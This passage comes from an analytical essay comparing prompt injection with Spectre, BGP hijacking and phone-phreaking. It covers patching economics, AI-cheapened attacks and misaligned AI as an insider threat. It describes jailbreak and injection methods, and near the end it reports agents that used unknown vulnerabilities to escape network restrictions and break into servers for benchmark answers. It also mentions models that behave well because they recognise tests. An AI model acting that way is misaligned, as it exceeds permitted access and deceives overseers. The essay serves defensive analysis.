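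| Attempts per hour | Tens of millions | A few, in public view | As many texts as the assistant reads, or as many as the attacker can afford on a private copy |
| Damage seen | No known real-world attack | Outages, diverted visitors, a malicious software update | Mostly demonstrations on real products |

The Spectre estimate comes from the original attack, which read about 10,000 bytes a second. Each byte took at least one attempt, so the attack made at least 36 million attempts an hour. The attacker who hijacked Softaculous's traffic carried out two waves in 33 hours.

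The comparison is weakest on the access an attacker needs. Spectre has caused no known damage, perhaps because anyone who can run a program on the victim's machine has easier ways to attack it. Prompt injection is already an easy attack, since the attacker only has to send an email. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that jailbreaking most models took little effort when they wrote. The lack of known damage from Spectre is therefore poor evidence that prompt injection will cause none.

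BGP is closer than Spectre to AI in the access an attacker needs, and its record is less comforting. Origin checks have stopped many hijacks, but the attackers who targeted Chinese providers in 2026 got around them by forging paths. Those attackers still needed a network and a provider willing to carry its routes, while a prompt injection requires neither.

### Can patching one attack at a time finish?

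Microsoft's forecast relies on what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, in which testers break a system, developers fix what the testers found, and the testers try again. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when such a process can end. They assume a finite list of attacks, each with at least some minimum chance of being found in every round while it still works. They also assume that every repair succeeds and that no later update undoes it. Under those conditions, the probability that the defender eventually blocks every attack is 1.

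How long this takes depends on how much each repair covers. Suppose *N* attacks work at the start, and each test picks one of the *N* at random, including any that the defender has already blocked. When *k* still work, a test finds one of them with probability *k*/*N*, so the next discovery takes *N*/*k* tests on average. Adding up these waits as *k* falls from *N* to 1 gives

*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*)

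The sum in brackets is the *N*-th harmonic number. For 1,000 attacks it is about 7.49, so the defender needs about 7,500 tests. Finding the first 900 attacks takes about 2,300 of these tests, and finding the last 100 takes about 5,200.

If one repair blocks a whole family of similar attacks, the same formula applies to the number of families.

| Attacks blocked by each repair | Families among 1,000 attacks | Expected tests |
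|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7,485 |
| 10 | 100 | 519 |
| 50 | 20 | 72 |
| 100 | 10 | 29 |

Both precedents include broad repairs of this kind. Separate page tables put almost all kernel memory out of Meltdown's reach, and a single Route Origin Authorization (ROA) invalidates every announcement of a prefix from the wrong network.

For prompt injection, the first assumption to fail is that there is a finite list of attacks to block. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^100 different 20-token messages. Even if only a tiny share of those work as attacks, nobody could block them one by one, so defence depends on repairs that cover whole families of attacks.

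The evidence on whether training provides such repairs is mixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models, whose later training was only in English, also resisted jailbreaks surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But another model, which usually refused illegal requests typed as text, often complied when the testers put the instructions on an image. Nasr and colleagues' results were more discouraging. One trained model resisted nearly every attack on a fixed list but failed against nearly every related attack that adapted to the model.

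Majumdar and Chavan also analyse a list that keeps growing, as it does when developers let a model accept longer inputs. One known jailbreak steers the model towards forbidden answers with more examples than a short input can hold. The defender still blocks each particular attack eventually, but there can always be another that works, and a persistent attacker needs only one. Customers have good reasons to want longer inputs, just as Cloudflare's customers wanted the longer running times that reduced its safety margin against Spectre.

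The assumption that repairs last is also doubtful. Majumdar and Chavan show that break-fix cycles can tolerate an occasional failed repair, because testers will get another chance to find the attack, provided the failed repair leaves earlier protection intact. However, further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Break-fix cycles can therefore end for a well-defined family of attacks if developers keep retesting that family after every update, but there is no comparable reason to expect them to end for prompt injection as a whole.

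### Two repairs that removed the cause

In the 1960s, anyone who played a tone of 2,600 hertz into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. The hacker John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* recounts how AT&T sometimes changed the tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret. These patches could stop particular tricks, but whistling didn't stop working entirely until the 1980s, when a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the network's commands off the voice line.

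AT&T controlled its network, so unlike BGP's reformers, it didn't have to persuade tens of thousands of others to change. Even so, the repair came roughly two decades after the attack. Honest callers lost nothing by it, because they had never needed their voices to control the switch, whereas a language model's users need the text they supply to affect what it does.

Memory-safe programming languages are the other example, and are directly relevant to Microsoft's forecast. Heartbleed let attackers read past the end of a message, whereas in a buffer overflow a program writes past the end of the space it has set aside. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in C, which doesn't check such writes. A program has a list with room for 100 numbers, and the computer may store another value, called "target", right after it. Writing a 101st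 number to the list then changes "target". An attacker who can do this may be able to overwrite the addresses that determine which code runs next, and so take over the machine.

Languages such as Python, Go and Rust are designed to prevent programs from reading memory beyond the bounds of their data. Rust makes programmers mark any code that bypasses its safety rules as "unsafe". Programmers no longer have to remember every length check themselves, and a forgotten check caused the flaw in OpenSSL. But old programs gain this protection only when somebody rewrites them, and it doesn't stop Spectre, which reads data before the processor has finished such checks.

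The alternative is to prove mathematically that a program written in an unsafe language never makes these mistakes, which takes enormous effort. Williams-King and colleagues illustrate the cost of very careful engineering in general with a NASA program of 400,000 lines. NASA spent about $30 million a year on it and reduced errors to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, which implies about four bugs in the whole program, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the rates they give for ordinary professional code.

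Williams-King and colleagues dispute that anyone has beaten memory bugs. Citing sources from 2019 to 2023, they estimate that these bugs make up about 70% of all reported vulnerabilities, and they argue that no defence added to unsafe languages has held up against determined attackers. A bug can be common and still hard to exploit, so this doesn't directly refute Bullwinkel and colleagues. But they give no figures for how far the damage from overflows has fallen, and the precedent suggests a slower and less complete success than their forecast implies. For decades, added defences made attacks harder, but only a change of language removed the cause. That change was possible because a language can enforce the exact rule that a program must not write outside its allotted memory, whereas prompt injection has no such rule for a new design to enforce.

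### How far AI is locked in

The telephone repair supports part of the claim that AI is not yet locked in. A company that runs its own model can replace it for every customer at once, and the leading companies release new models every few months. They don't have to persuade independent network operators to upgrade together, as a fix to BGP would require.

Downloaded models are an exception, because their developers can't recall them. The standards that connect models to other software are becoming another exception. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have already declined to change an insecure default that many applications use. Williams-King and colleagues also liken AI models to BGP because developers add security late, training a model on general text first and only then training it to refuse certain requests. They expect this to leave gaps, as later additions to BGP did. But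 developers can start over with the next model, which nobody can do with the internet.

A second kind of lock-in is more like Spectre's. People use language models because the models respond flexibly to whatever they read, so they will resist a design that removes this flexibility. CaMeL, which fixes an assistant's plan before any model reads the untrusted text, is the closest thing so far to a separate signalling channel, but it can't handle tasks where the plan depends on what the text says.

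Developers can still avoid the problem in many products by choosing a narrower tool. In Schneier's example of a traffic camera that uses a general model, a driver might hold up a sign that makes the model ignore a particular licence plate. A vision model that can only read plates has no instructions to override, though an altered picture might still cause it to misread a plate. The claim about lock-in is therefore right about who can make changes, at least for hosted models, but wrong if it implies that developers have a secure design with the same abilities ready to adopt. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output and may reveal any private information in its input. Designers can apply that advice to each product now, before customers come to depend on something less safe.

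### When attacks become cheap

Raising the cost of attacks helps less if AI lowers it again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which would pay for about 34 minutes of an expert's time at the $300 an hour assumed earlier. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

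The test was easier than a real break-in would be because the models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model completed 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest. These results are a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's, but well-protected systems still stopped GPT-6 Astra most of the time.

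Attackers can also use open models and remove their safeguards. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's figures for one long attack test on a simulated network. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper run didn't necessarily get as far. But on individual tasks that both models being compared could solve reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 to $15 for the Opus models.

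Majumdar and Chavan's paper includes a game that shows what such price cuts do to deterrence. The defender first chooses how much to spend on finding a vulnerability and on ending a break-in. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. An attack isn't worth starting if

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

where *m* is the rate at which the defender finds the vulnerability, *μ* the rate at which it ends a break-in, *v* what the attacker gains per day of access, *r* how productive a unit of the attacker's effort is, and *c* what that unit costs. If the two sides start out equal and the attacker's cost then falls to a tenth, the right side becomes ten times as large. The attacker now has a reason to search, and under the model's formula gets in first about 68% of the time. The defender can restore deterrence by making both discovery and repair about 3.2 times as fast, or one of them ten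 times as fast.

The game probably understates the problem some attacks pose, because it assumes that the attacker's gain grows with the time spent inside the system. An attacker who needs only a password can take it in seconds, so ending the break-in sooner barely reduces the gain.

Defenders are far from repairing flaws ten times faster. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* quotes a researcher whose team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. The median time companies took to patch critical bugs rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. A company that patches at the 2025 median pace would be exposed to such an attacker for about six weeks, though one case doesn't establish how fast attackers typically are.

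For several months these abilities had little visible effect. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the UK's NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC found their tools noisy and easy to detect, and said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

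AI helps attackers exploit some of these three flaws more than others. A new Spectre attack takes months of expert study, which AI may shorten, but the attacker still has to get a program onto the victim's machine and read memory at whatever speed the chip allows. A BGP hijacker still needs a network and a careless provider. Almost all the work in a prompt injection is finding a text that succeeds, which language models already do well. Safeguards that only make this search longer are therefore likely to lose value fastest. Limits on the assistant's permissions should last better, because an easier search doesn't give the attacker a tool that the assistant lacks.

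### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, if the defender's cost of discovery falls as fast as the attacker's, the defender can buy ten times as much discovery for about the same money.

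Finding a flaw is only part of the work, though. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents both attack and repair software with unpublished flaws. Repairs scored higher than attacks in two of the five software environments and lower in the other three. The researchers also tested three systems on 209 published memory bugs.

| System | Successful attacks (of 209) | Successful repairs (of 209) |
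|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

A repair counted as successful if it stopped the known attack, which is a generous standard. In a separate set of 524 checks on defenders' work after the original exploit had stopped working, another exploit succeeded in 92, or about 18%. Some of those checks took place partway through a repair, so the share for finished patches may be lower. Still, the result is a good reason to test a patch against new attacks before trusting it.

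The people Axios interviewed expect AI eventually to find and patch flaws before attackers do, and to write software without them, but only after two or three years in which attackers benefit more. This is plausible for memory bugs, because the fix is known and the remaining work is mostly rewriting old code. AI can help less with prompt injection as long as nobody knows how to design a system that prevents it. Until then, AI can find more injections for developers to train models against, but the question of how much each fix covers remains.

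### Software that works against its developers

Outside attackers exploit Spectre and the flaws in BGP. A processor leaks a secret because an attacker has caused it to make a wrong prediction, and the processor has no aims of its own. Sinha and colleagues point out that with a misaligned AI system, one that acts against its developers' intentions, the software itself is the adversary. They judged in 2025 that such systems seemed to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios.

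That judgement looks dated after a July 2026 incident that Heldt and colleagues describe. OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards were trying to solve a security benchmark. They coordinated through unauthorised channels, used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get around network restrictions, and broke into servers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the benchmark's solutions. The incident shows that a model can defeat a barrier because it blocks the model's task, but it doesn't show a general wish to escape control.

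Neither precedent offers a way to measure the risk from a flaw in an AI model. Researchers can repeat a Spectre attack on the same chip and expect much the same result, but a model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Williams-King and colleagues compare this with malicious programs that look for signs of a virtual machine, such as a small hard drive or an odd number of processor cores, and do nothing harmful if they find them. Economic reasoning about the cost of attacks also doesn't apply well to AI, because a model doesn't pay for its attempts and may not value success in money.

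Security teams have some experience with trusted insiders who turn against their employer, and Sinha and colleagues suggest drawing on it. An employer can't read an employee's intentions, so it limits what each person can access, requires a second person's approval for dangerous actions and keeps records that the employee can't alter. Developers can apply the same controls to a model without first knowing whether it is misaligned, but a model that can find unknown vulnerabilities may get past these controls in ways that few employees could.
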